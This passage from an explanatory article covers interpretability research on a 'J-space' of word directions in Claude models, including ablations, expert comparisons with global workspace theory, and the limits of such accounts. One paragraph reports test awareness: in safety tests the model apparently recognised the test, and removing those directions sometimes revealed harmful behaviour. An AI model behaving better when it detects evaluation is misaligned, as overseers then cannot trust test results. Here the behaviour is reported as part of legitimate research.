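Some arithmetic passes through the J-space. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers in Opus 4.5. But swapping number words worked poorly in other tests. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens fails to find the right directions for them.

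In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and pick out answers from a passage, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

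The study also casts doubt on one of Holtzman and Tan's arguments for prompting, that language models are not subject to observer effects. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, as though the model had recognised the test. Removing the directions for these words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. The model may therefore behave differently in a test than elsewhere, which is a problem for any conclusion based on prompts alone.

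### Objections to the workspace

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They welcomed the result but listed several differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly once a stimulus is strong enough. Dehaene and colleagues call this ignition, and they thought the first draft had not shown it.

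In response, the researchers gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This resembles ignition, but it does not show that concepts compete for entry as they do in people. The J-space also holds about 25 words at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the 25 are different aspects of the same idea.

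Another difference is that activity in the brain circulates, whereas in a transformer it passes through each layer once per word. The layers can still carry out steps in order, as they did for 21, 42 and 49, and each new word can draw on earlier ones. At a coarse level of description, the two systems might therefore follow the same procedure but implement it differently.

In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that the study provides evidence relevant to consciousness, but they are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. They also stress that having information available for report is conceptually distinct from having experiences, and the study takes no position on experience.

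The lens selects activations by their effect on the model's words, so they were bound to be connected to what the model reports. Their role in silent reasoning is more surprising and is stronger evidence. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space has a similar problem. The researchers suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" for language models, but that definition would make the claim true whatever they found. Testing the claim requires a separate criterion, such as how often a task occurs in the training text. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss others. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so not all of them are specific to Claude.

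### How much these accounts cover

The figures from these studies measure different things, so they can't be combined into an overall share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, and none of them gives that share on its own. The quarter in the 2025 study is a share of the prompts the researchers chose to examine. The 10% in the 2026 study is a share of the variation in activations, and the 54% to 70% is a success rate for one kind of intervention.

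Negative results are also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with it, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude in their survey that most current research addresses only fragments of the task of reverse-engineering a network. The 2026 study found that removing the strongest J-space directions while Sonnet 4.5 read ordinary text changed the model's next-word predictions little at most positions. Anthropic therefore states that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. Researchers have detailed accounts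 of only a few of the procedures that don't involve the J-space, such as the one for breaking lines.
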